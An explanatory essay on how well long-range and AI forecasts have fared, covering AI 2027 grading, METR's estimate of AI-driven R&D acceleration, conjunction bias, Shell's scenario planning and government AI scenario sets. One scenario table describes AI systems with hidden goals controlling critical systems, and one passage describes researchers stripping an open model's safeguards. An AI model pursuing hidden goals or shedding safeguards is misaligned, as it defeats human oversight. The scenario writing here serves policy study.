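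Binder gives a reason why such rights might weaken. Governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has helped keep rulers accountable. If machines produced the wealth and did the fighting, citizens would lose that leverage, as they already have in some states that depend on oil revenue.

For most of history, expecting things to stay the same was a good forecast. Bostrom quotes the economist Robert Heilbroner, who found no sign in the papyri and cuneiform tablets of the first states that anybody expected ordinary people's material conditions to change. Some laws have lasted too, such as England's Treason Act of 1351, which is still in force in amended form. But the statutes restricting which fabrics and furs people could wear disappeared centuries ago, and a lawyer in 1351 would have had trouble guessing which laws would survive. Someone who describes the year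 2500 can at least name the laws the description relies on, and say who would still want to enforce them and have the power to do it.

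## How long-range and AI forecasts have turned out

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that he could learn very little from old forecasts about how accurate forecasts of ten years or more tend to be, even though the year 2000, once a favourite date for forecasts of the distant future, had passed. He studied the question because the grant-maker he worked for wanted to know how far to trust its own long-range forecasts.

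### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Many long-range forecasts are too vague to check properly, though some give a figure that can be compared with what happened. In 1972 a forecaster expected carbon dioxide in the air to reach 380 parts per million by 2000, which was slightly too high, as the actual figure was about 370. In 1964 other forecasters expected "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988, but didn't say how accurate those would have to be to count as reliable. Another forecaster that year expected a central store of data with "wide access". That describes the internet quite well, but the decade in which it came true depends on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people.

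Precise wording doesn't always make a forecast easy to check. One forecast made in 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million inhabitants by 2000. Researchers commissioned by Muehlhauser found two sources on city populations, but neither had a figure for 2000, so they had to guess.

Even a clear hit or miss means little unless the forecaster gave a probability. Someone who gets half their forecasts right has done well if they gave each one a 50% chance, and badly if they gave each one 90%. Most of the old forecasters wrote only "possibly" or "likely", or gave no indication of likelihood. The difficulty of the questions matters too. Anyone could have forecast in 2019 that more than five billion people would be alive in 2029, and a long list of such easy forecasts would have a high success rate without showing any skill. To detect skill, a researcher has to compare the experts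 with a baseline, such as a poll of educated people at the time or a straight continuation of the trend. Old studies rarely include one.

Muehlhauser also doubts that the forecasters had much reason to try hard. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with the best-known long-range studies ever went back to check them. Psychologists have run far better experiments on forecasting, but mostly over short periods. Most questions in the Good Judgment Project, the tournament that made superforecasters famous, ran for one to six months.

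### A hundred innovations and three novelists

*The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, lists a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright scored the list in 2002, as Muehlhauser (2016) describes in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. Eight judges with scientific backgrounds rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% of the forecasts met that standard.

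The judges rated the widespread use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts straight into homes among the best forecasts, and human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives among the worst. Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, a far higher share than for the rest, and credited this to long-running trends in the cost and power of the underlying technology.

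Nobody polled other experts about the same list in 1967, so it is hard to say whether 45% is a good score, but it is much worse than Kahn and Wiener expected. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for "a great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, to which they gave even odds, "give or take a factor of five", or about 17% to 83%. They must therefore have put nearly everything on the first list above 83%, so getting only 45% right means they were very overconfident. The second list also counts against a gentler reading that Muehlhauser considers, in which "a great likelihood" meant something like 65–90%.

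All of Kahn and Wiener's misses were innovations that had not arrived by 2000. This is less informative than it seems, because they listed only things they expected to happen, so the inventions they failed to think of were not counted as misses.

Two of three famous science fiction writers did about as well. In 2022 the research group Arb collected old predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Leaving out ambiguous cases and near misses, Arb found that Asimov was right on 23 of 52 predictions (44%), Clarke on 129 of 277 (47%) and Heinlein on 13 of 54 (24%). Holden Karnofsky, who asked for the study, concluded that the record of futurists "seems fine". He meant that it is no good reason to dismiss long-range forecasts as hopeless, especially since the three writers mostly made their predictions casually.

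Dan Luu, a software engineer, reached a much harsher verdict the same year. He took his futurists from a Wikipedia list to avoid choosing people for their successes, and found that all of them had poor records. By his count, the inventor Ray Kurzweil was right about 7% of the time. Luu also thought the grading behind Karnofsky's conclusion was too generous. Some of the gap between 47% and 7% must reflect real differences between Clarke and Kurzweil, but some of it comes from how much credit each grader gave to predictions that were nearly right. I wouldn't put much weight on either percentage, because the predictions are so loose.

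### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

The best evidence on forecasts more than ten years ahead comes from forecasters who gave probabilities. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and well-informed generalists how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers and back the claim with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), after the 25-year forecasts had come due.

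They chose these subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. Nuclear arsenals and borders change slowly, and scholars know some of the causes, so predicting them 25 years ahead is easier than naming the American president. It is still harder than seeing that Pakistan was more likely than Iceland to build a nuclear weapon.

One measure of accuracy is the "area under the curve", or AUC. If you pick at random one country that became a nuclear power and one that did not, the AUC is the chance that the forecaster gave the first country the higher probability. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. In forecasts of nuclear weapons 25 years ahead, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89, according to *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*. On borders, even the five-year forecasts scored only 0.86, and specialists did no better than generalists.

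These scores are impressive, but AUC measures only ranking. A forecaster who gave Pakistan 60% and Iceland 30% would get full marks for that pair, even though 30% is far too high for Iceland. Tetlock and colleagues also acknowledge small samples, a crude test of expertise, a flawed probability scale and a schedule that left people little time to think. The result also depends on how history happened to go. When they rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired the bomb before 2022, the specialists' advantage grew, but it disappeared when they assumed that a nuclear war had broken out.

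People also often miscalculate how risk accumulates over long periods. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Adding the yearly chances wrongly gives 100%, and averaging them wrongly gives 1%. People can make the same mistakes when they extend a yearly probability of AI catastrophe over many years.

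The study is less relevant to life after AGI because Tetlock and colleagues picked only slow-moving variables, which change in fewer than a quarter of cases over 25 years. A forecaster can do well on those by knowing the present in detail. That knowledge would help less if AGI sped up technology and politics, because much less of the present would last for 25 years.

### *What 2026 Looks Like* and *AI 2027*

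Forecasts about AI have shorter horizons, and some of their authors have graded them in public. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story meant as the most plausible detailed account he could write. He expected companies to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training a single model, chatbots to become popular, and programmers to build useful systems out of many calls to language models. Most of this happened. He expected AI to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's program Cicero already ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. He also expected propaganda and censorship by AI to help split the internet into separate political zones by 2026, which has happened much less than he feared.

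This record is one reason people paid attention to *AI 2027* in April 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland called themselves highly uncertain and hoped the story would "rhyme with reality" enough to help people prepare. They and their co-authors drew on extrapolated trends, about 25 tabletop exercises in which people played governments and AI companies, comments from more than a hundred readers, and Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI. They wrote the story one period at a time, each following from the last, until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and repeated the process. In the published version, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates coding early in 2027 and builds superintelligence by the end of that year, while a Chinese rival tries to catch up. They wrote a catastrophic ending first and a more hopeful one afterwards.

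In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its scenario's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It estimated that progress on the quantitative predictions was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and it judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule. For example, computer-using agents appeared in mid-2025 and struggled to find users. The race between American companies was closer than in the scenario, with a lead of at most two months instead of three to nine.

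### How the pace multiplier works

A pace multiplier is the time a scenario took to reach the real world's current level, divided by the time the real world took. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, when OpenAI was worth $300 billion. The scenario has valuations of $500 billion by June, two months after publication, but OpenAI's was at that level in October, six months after publication. By this measure, valuation grew at two-sixths of the predicted pace, or about 0.33x.

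The multiplier can depend on how one assumes the quantity grew between the scenario's stated points. Suppose a scenario has a quantity rising from 10 to 40 in a year, but the actual figure after a year is 20. With exponential growth, the scenario reached 20 after six months, which gives a multiplier of 0.5, while with linear growth it reached 20 after four months, which gives 0.33.

The method of averaging matters even more. The AI Futures Project got between 58% and 66% when it averaged by category, but averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace, so they pull up any average that counts each prediction once. Suppose, for example, that the seven computing predictions were at 95% and the other eight, in four categories, were at 55%. The average would be about 74% over predictions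 but 63% over the five categories. The AI Futures Project prefers categories because it thinks the main uncertainty is how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power, not how much computing power there will be. That is a sensible reason, but someone who cared mainly about data centres could just as reasonably report 84%.

Revising a forecast's starting point can also distort its grade. The scenario included estimates of "uplift", or how much AI speeds up research on AI software. After it was published, METR ran an experiment in which experienced programmers took longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools. The forecasters then lowered their estimate for early 2025. Their new estimate for late 2025 was about the same as their old one for early 2025, which makes it look as if a year of progress had achieved nothing. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project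 said this arguably makes the scenario's grade unfairly harsh.

Dividing the scenario's timetable by a pace multiplier gives revised dates. The rapid part of *AI 2027* starts about 21 months after publication and ends after about 33. At 65% of that pace, it would start after about 32 months and end after about 51, running from late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project moved this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff.

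The second grading, in August 2026, gave a higher figure than the first. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* puts progress at 70–90% of the predicted pace, depending on the metrics and the average used, with an overall estimate of about 75%, up from 65%. Some of that rise may come from a change in what was counted, because the forecasters had removed old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. One of those was among their worst misses. They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, to rise from 72% to 85%, but it reached only 74.5%.

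They also listed clear misses. The scenario has China merging its AI projects and making chip acquisition a national priority by mid-2026, but China had done neither. Their biggest numerical error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in the public's mind, though they suspect they chose a poor survey to measure it.

### A faulty model and a review after one year

The dates in *AI 2027* came partly from a computer model, which the blogger titotal criticised in June 2025. Some runs of the model assumed that each doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete, would take 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a limited time. If the first takes five months, all of them together take 5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), or 50 months, so the model reaches a horizon of any length within about four years, and AI's starting capability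 makes little difference. titotal argued that neither the past data nor the authors' reasons justified such a curve, and also found that a graph the authors had shared did not match their model.

The AI Futures Project has since acknowledged the error in the graph, which had a large effect on the grading. By early 2026, METR's 80% measure was well behind schedule when compared with the faulty curve, moving at 0.66x its pace, but about on schedule when compared with a central curve from the actual model, at 1.04x.

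In December 2025 the group replaced the model with one that put full automation of coding several years later, mainly because it included less help from AI before that point. Lifland had never fully trusted the old model. Its date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, while his own median was 2030, and in August 2026 he still thought 2030 looked more accurate. So titotal seems to have been right about the model. But in April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Time horizons were doubling faster than the three forecasters had thought, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

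FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed the most cautious of the original timelines, with a median of 2032 for superhuman coders. Its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) lists parallels between the scenario and events of the following year. In the scenario, a model becomes good at hacking as a side effect of learning to code, and Anthropic gave much the same explanation for the hacking ability of its Mythos model. The leading company in the scenario keeps its best model to itself, and Anthropic restricted Mythos to about 40 organisations. The government in the scenario also sidelines people sympathetic to AI safety, and in February 2026 the US defence secretary designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused some of the Pentagon's terms, though a judge later blocked the designation.

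These parallels are striking, but anyone who looks for matches in a long story will find some. FutureSearch's reviewer admits that there is no way to count how many details were right, and points out that China has played a much smaller part than in the scenario. FutureSearch moved its own forecast by only one year, to 2031.

### Other records of AI forecasts

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI, asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. It fixed the questions in advance, which avoids the problem of picking out predictions that match events after the fact. Most of the respondents were early in their careers, expected very capable AI soon and worried about it. Epoch AI analysed the answers with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

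| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | The forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | about right |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | about right |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | too high |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | too low |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | too low |
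| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | too low |
| Americans who call technology the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | too high |

The forecasts for mathematics and software look slightly better than they were, because some people answered after OpenAI's o3 model had raised those scores to 24% and 72%, soon after the survey opened. The revenue forecast looks worse than it was, because its starting figure was out of date and the true one was about $6.4 billion. But even someone who tripled the true figure, which was at the high end of the growth respondents assumed, would have forecast $19 billion. Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from biological and similar weapons to "high", which it did.

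Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*, argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible and that an intelligence explosion could follow. *Situational Awareness: a two-year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essays' claims as on track, two as open and two as impossible to judge yet. It marks the claim that open-source models would fade as wrong. Revenue also fell short of the roughly $100 billion a year that Aschenbrenner had sketched, with the most generous estimate in March 2026 at about $60 billion. The claims that people most want to know about, including the one about AI doing the work of an AI researcher, are among those still open.

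The annual State of AI Report has a longer record. It ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them itself in the following edition. Of 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial hit is worth half. The hit rate depends on how daring the predictions were, so 48% could reflect either poor judgement or harder, more interesting questions.

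### An acceleration that the models missed

In 2026 the more notable errors were underestimates. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher described having expected that AI agents would still fail about half the time at 24-hour software tasks at the end of the year. By February, Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of METR's 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and that forecast no longer looked plausible. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), another forecaster had expected AI to handle tasks about four times as long when the results were easy to check, but the actual factor was about 20.

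The largest surprise came in November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, which was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their forecasts had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%.

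The August figure (75% of the scenario's pace) and the November figure (five months ahead of it) seem inconsistent, but they measure different things. The first averages many metrics, including company valuations, while the second uses only the speed-up due to AI and rests on one uncertain estimate. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. If the whole acceleration were only 1.4-fold, AI could hardly account for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

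The forecasters changed their forecasts substantially in response. In August, Lifland's median for an Automated Coder was January 2030, with a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070. By November, he and all his co-authors expected a more advanced milestone, AI that can replace a company's human researchers, in 2027. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many other people who revised their timelines after the METR report, along with many sceptics. Because so many people revised their timelines in response to the same report, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

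### Which way the errors ran

Some forecasts have overestimated the speed of AI progress and others have underestimated it. Kahn and Wiener expected too much by 2000. *AI 2027* predicted somewhat faster progress for 2025 than occurred, while the AI Digest's respondents were mostly right or too slow. By late 2026, even some of the people with the shortest timelines had underestimated progress.

The errors differ by subject. Forecasters did best on test scores and computing power, where they had trends to continue. They did worse on revenue, and they overestimated some responses from people and governments while underestimating others. Both the AI Digest's respondents and *AI 2027* expected more public concern than there was, and *AI 2027* also expected a much bigger push from China. But the US government clashed with an AI company over safety about a year earlier than the closest event in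 *AI 2027*.

### From a few years to a decade, and to centuries

Over periods of one to five years, extrapolating AI trends has worked fairly well, with misses of about a factor of two on fast-growing quantities such as revenue. It does worse when the growth rate changes. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the length of tasks AI can do grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year by early 2026. Over two years, the old rate gives ninefold growth and the new rate gives a hundredfold.

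*AI 2027* mostly continues existing trends in its account of 2025, but its account of late 2027 depends on a theory about how much automated researchers would speed up progress. Nobody has yet seen AI take over AI research. Accurate predictions about 2025 support the theory only if people who reject it would have done worse on the same questions.

In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected AI to outdo humans at every task by 2030 predicted 2025 benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Accuracy on these benchmarks is therefore no reason to trust either group about the 2030s.

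METR's report is more useful here, because people disagreed beforehand about how much AI would speed up research by now. If the estimate holds, those who expected little effect before 2030 were wrong. But METR measured a speed-up of 1.7 times, and the intelligence explosion that Erdil describes would be a speed-up of 20 times. The speed-up could still reach 20, or it could level off at three because experiments need computing power that AI can't supply. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but its evidence only extends about that far.

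The pace multiplier doesn't help much with the decade after AGI either. At 75% of the pace, every event in *AI 2027* takes a third longer to arrive. This can correct a scenario that has the right events at the wrong speed, but not one that depends on China doing something it never does. And most of what people want to know about that decade concerns governments, ownership and public opinion, the subjects on which forecasters have done worst.

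Forecasts that span centuries have no track record. Tetlock's 25-year results come closest, and they show that accuracy declines at different rates for different subjects, so there is no general curve to extend to the year 2500. In 1997 he also asked for the probability of nuclear war over the next 50 and 100 years, and the last of those forecasts comes due in 2097. Anyone making a claim about the distant future today has to defend it on other grounds, as Karnofsky does when he argues from the number of atoms in the galaxy.

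## How detailed scenarios help planners and how they mislead

Adding a detail to a story about the future can never make it more likely to come true, because every future that fits the more detailed story also fits the original. Statisticians call this the conjunction rule. *AI 2027* was therefore always less likely to come true as written than the bare claim that somebody would build superintelligence by the end of 2027.

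A scenario's probability falls quickly as steps are added, even when every step looks safe, as with the nine-part argument that Cowen mocked. If a scenario has ten steps, each 90% likely given the earlier ones, its probability is 0.9^10, or about 35%. For the whole scenario to be 90% likely, each step would have to be about 99% likely, and hardly anyone can be that sure how a foreign government will react to a technology that doesn't exist yet.

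### Why a story can seem likelier than its ending

People often judge a story to be more likely when it has more detail. In a study published in 1983, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high, even though an invasion and a suspension together cannot be more likely than a suspension alone.

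In the analysts' defence, each of them saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. Those who read about the suspension alone may never have thought of Poland, and learning of a new way an event could happen should raise one's estimate of its probability. On this reading, the 0.14% estimate was too low, and the detail helped by pointing to a cause that analysts might otherwise have missed.

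That defence fails for another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, in which students saw both statements side by side. They had to say which was more probable: that a man picked at random from a health survey had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55. The second can't be more probable, but 58% chose it. When the age belonged to a different man, only 29% made the mistake. The link between age and heart attacks seems to have made the combination persuasive. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people naturally judge how likely an effect is given its cause, and that this higher figure raises their estimate of cause and effect together. Someone reading an AI scenario may likewise agree that a race between two states would lead them to skip safety tests, and then expect skipped tests without asking how likely the race was.

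Imagining an outcome can be enough to make it seem more likely. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. In the first, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 US presidential election. Students who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than students who imagined Ford winning did. Also asking students to explain the imagined result made no further difference. In the second, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but their predictions of the team's win–loss record didn't change. The effect was therefore somewhat inconsistent, and neither experiment tested a scenario as long or as distant as a story about superintelligence.

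Detailed scenarios can mislead their authors as well as their readers. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* acknowledges that people who have written out a scenario in detail may overestimate its likelihood, because they can picture it more easily than the ones they haven't written.

Stories also favour some kinds of outcome over others. Tversky and Kahneman point out that a careful plan succeeds through a sequence of likely steps but can fail in many unlikely ways. A writer can easily narrate the success of a treaty to limit AI, in which the two states sign, inspectors arrive and the data centres pass inspection. To narrate its failure, the writer has to pick a single cause, such as a hidden data centre, a lost vote in the Senate or a coup. Each cause seems far-fetched alone, but together they may be more likely than success.

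### One path among many

Defenders of detailed scenarios reply that a scenario is one sample from many possible futures. Any exact course of events is improbable in advance, including the one that happens. A list predicting every result of next year's football season will get some wrong, but a list with ordinary scores still gives a better idea of what a season is like than one in which the same team wins every match by nine goals. A scenario's low probability is therefore a problem only if readers treat it as a forecast.

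The reply is fair, but we can learn very little about the range of possible futures from one sample. Scenario writers also choose their sample because it is interesting, rather than drawing it at random.

A better defence of detail is that it exposes assumptions to criticism. "The great powers will agree to slow down" gives a critic little to dispute. Someone writing a detailed story has to specify who proposes the agreement, what each side gives up and how either would catch the other cheating, and critics can dispute each of these. *AI 2027* was published along with its model, which allowed the blogger titotal to find the faulty curve behind the story.

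Tversky and Kahneman think scenarios can usefully stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and set bounds on its probability. If a ten-step story has a 35% chance of happening, the conjunction rule implies that its ending has at least a 35% chance, since the ending might also come about in some other way. They object to using scenarios as the main tool for estimating probabilities, which is not how most professional planners use them.

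### Scenario planning at Shell

Herman Kahn, whose list of innovations for the year 2000 proved about 45% right, also helped pioneer the use of scenarios. As an analyst at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, he wrote accounts of how a nuclear war might start and develop to get officers and officials to think through situations they would rather have ignored. Pierre Wack, a planner at the French branch of the oil company Shell, knew Kahn's approach and wanted to try it in business.

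Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, describes the first attempt at scenarios, at Shell France, as a failure. The company faced two obvious uncertainties: how much natural gas would be available, and whether the government would open up the oil market. Combining them gave four scenarios that pointed to four simple, conflicting strategies, and managers couldn't do anything with them. Wack came to think most companies' scenarios had the same defect of only restating the problem, for example by telling a manager that oil may cost $20 or $40 a barrel.

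Wack next separated what was uncertain from what was already settled. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, for example, a flood will reach the foot of the Himalayas within two days and Benares several days later. His team looked for similar facts about oil by asking what each producing country wanted. Saudi Arabia would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, so it had good reason to leave oil in the ground. Iran's reserves would begin to shrink, so it would want higher prices instead of higher output. The team found no country with both plentiful oil and a use for all the money it could earn. Meanwhile, demand was rising fast, especially in Japan.

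In September 1972 the team presented Shell's top managers with six scenarios in two families. In the first family, the oil supply was disrupted in 1975, and in the second, there was enough oil. One scenario in the second family, which the planners named "three miracles", set out what would have to happen for Shell to keep expanding as usual. Companies would have to find huge new reserves in every oil region at once, and producing countries would have to pump as much as their customers wanted. Because there would be no spare capacity, supplies would also have to escape any interruption by war or accident. Shell's own exploration staff put the chance of finding enough oil at 30% for each region. With just three independent regions, the chance of finding enough in all of them would be under 3%. Wack was in effect using the conjunction rule against a story that managers already believed but had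 never spelled out.

The presentation impressed the managers, but no more than a third of Shell's most important decision centres acted on it over the following months. Wack concluded that managers act on a mental picture of how their business works, which he called their "microcosm", and that even a good document has no effect if it leaves this picture unchanged. In the 1973 scenarios, the planners therefore presented the disruption as the normal expectation and compared Shell to a canoeist who hears white water around the bend. Two "phantom" scenarios delayed the crisis by five and fifteen years, so that managers could see how much they would regret having prepared too early. The oil embargo came that autumn, about two years before the date in the 1972 scenarios.

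Shell's most famous success with scenario planning seems to have depended partly on prediction, although according to Harvard Business Review (2013) its style of planning has never really been about predicting the future. Wack didn't claim to know when the oil crisis would come or how high prices would go, but by 1973 he was certain that they would rise steeply, and he discarded the scenarios in which they didn't. If he had been wrong, a company that slowed its building of refineries and tankers would have lost business to its rivals. The scenarios helped because the forecast was good and they got managers to act on it.

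### Robust decision making

Wack's method gives no rule for choosing between policies when nobody can make such a forecast. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) see two weaknesses in scenario planning as companies and governments usually practise it: any choice of three or four scenarios is arbitrary and will leave out important futures, and planners have no systematic way to compare policies across the scenarios they choose.

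Their alternative, robust decision making, is meant for deep uncertainty, in which people can't agree on the probabilities, on how the system works or on which outcomes are better. A computer generates hundreds to millions of scenarios and tests every policy in each. Planners then look for a robust policy, one that does reasonably well compared with the other policies in a wide range of futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

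The comparison uses regret, which is the score of the best available policy in a given future minus the score of the policy being judged. Suppose a government is deciding how to prepare for job losses caused by AI. It could wait, start paying income support now, or pass a law that starts support automatically once unemployment reaches 8%. The table gives invented scores out of 100, with regret in brackets.

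| Policy | AI progress slows | Progress continues | Progress takes off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 90 (0) | 60 (15) | 10 (70) | 70 |
| Start support now | 50 (40) | 75 (0) | 80 (0) | 40 |
| Automatic support | 80 (10) | 70 (5) | 60 (20) | 20 |

Waiting is the best policy if progress slows, because the government saves its money, but it is disastrous if progress takes off. Automatic support has the smallest maximum regret, 20, though it isn't the best policy in any column. Policies that adapt to events often do well in such tests because they don't commit the government to one view of the future.

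The answer depends on which futures the planners include. In a fourth future, firms could stop hiring instead of laying people off, and discouraged workers could give up looking for jobs. Those workers would no longer count as unemployed, so the official rate would never reach 8% and automatic support would never start. If automatic support scores 10 in this future and immediate support scores 75, the largest regret of automatic support rises from 20 to 65, and immediate support becomes the safest choice.

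A sensible planner would add a second trigger at this point, based on the share of adults in work, rather than simply switch policies. Lempert and colleagues build this kind of repair into their method. In their main example, about economic growth and the environment in the twenty-first century, they found that no fixed policy was robust. They had the computer search for the future in which each promising policy did worst, then revised the policy in response. The policy they ended with sets ten-year environmental targets and is adjusted every year to meet them, within a limit on costs. Finally, they asked a panel of colleagues to invent surprises and tested the policy against those.

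The rule of choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest is older, and the statistician Leonard Savage discussed it around 1950. Lempert and colleagues borrow from it but don't apply it mechanically, partly because a single far-fetched disaster can determine the result. They also score each policy under several sets of values, because a taxpayer and a laid-off accountant would fill in the table above quite differently. They accept that robustness doesn't suit everyone. An entrepreneur who would accept nine failures for one enormous success has little reason to choose a policy that is never the best.

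### Scenario sets for governments

Governments and think tanks now write AI scenarios to help officials test policies. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures, grouped by how capable AI has become.

| Scenario | AI by 2030 | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | little economic gain, limited job losses |
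| Open Frontier | as in Slow Burn | freely available models nearly match the best private ones, and misuse is widespread |
| Augmented Growth | matches most people at most cognitive tasks | an economic boom in which people stay involved in most work |
| Transformation Economy | as in Augmented Growth | large job losses, with most of the profits going abroad |
| Take-Off | outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | an arms race, and AI systems with hidden goals that control critical systems |

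The office developed its method in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They chose five uncertainties that seemed important and hard to resolve, such as how fast AI would improve and how far states would cooperate. Each had two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. The office removed the implausible or incoherent ones, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. For the 2026 edition, the office added job losses as a sixth uncertainty and rewrote all the stories. It also added a new story, Augmented Growth, because the earlier set gave too little space to the benefits of AI.

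The scenarios leave out any action by the British government so that departments can add their own policies and see what changes. The office recommends three exercises. In "backcasting", officials describe the future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. In stress testing, they run a policy through all five scenarios and note where it fails. In the third, they consider shocks, including the failure of policies they expect to work. For example, safety checks agreed between governments and AI companies might fail because nobody can test a general-purpose system in all its uses. The office also tells officials to decide what they would measure to tell which future is approaching.

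The Department of Health and Social Care has adapted the set. It treated advanced AI as a given, kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators and others about whether the extended scenarios were believable and what they would mean for patients and staff.

*The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, also has five scenarios, each with two endings: Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. In Plateau, progress slows until a leading company gambles on one enormous training run in 2027. In one ending, the run disappoints, investors leave, and cheap, modest AI tools spread at a pace people can adjust to. In the other, it succeeds, a rival openly releases a similar model, and by December a group of researchers has removed that model's safeguards, which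 sets off a wave of automated hacking. An official can compare the endings to see how much a policy's value depends on the result of the training run. Helping small firms secure their computers, for example, would be useful in both endings, but much more so in the second.

The Centre for Future Generations reduced 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. These have 512 possible sets of answers. Its staff discarded the sets they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised the stories using comments from 20 outside experts.

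The centre excluded as "irrelevant" futures in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse, though it didn't consider them unlikely. It thought misuse mattered more for policy and wanted to keep the number of stories manageable. That is a reasonable way to choose what officials should prepare for. But because of this choice, powerful open models lead to large-scale misuse throughout the set, and a reader who took that pattern as evidence about open models would be badly misled.

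### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project uses scenarios to test individual proposals, a practice it calls scenario scrutiny. Someone who recommends a policy should try to write a plausible story in which the policy makes things better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether every government and company is acting in its own best interests. If any are not, the writer has to explain why.

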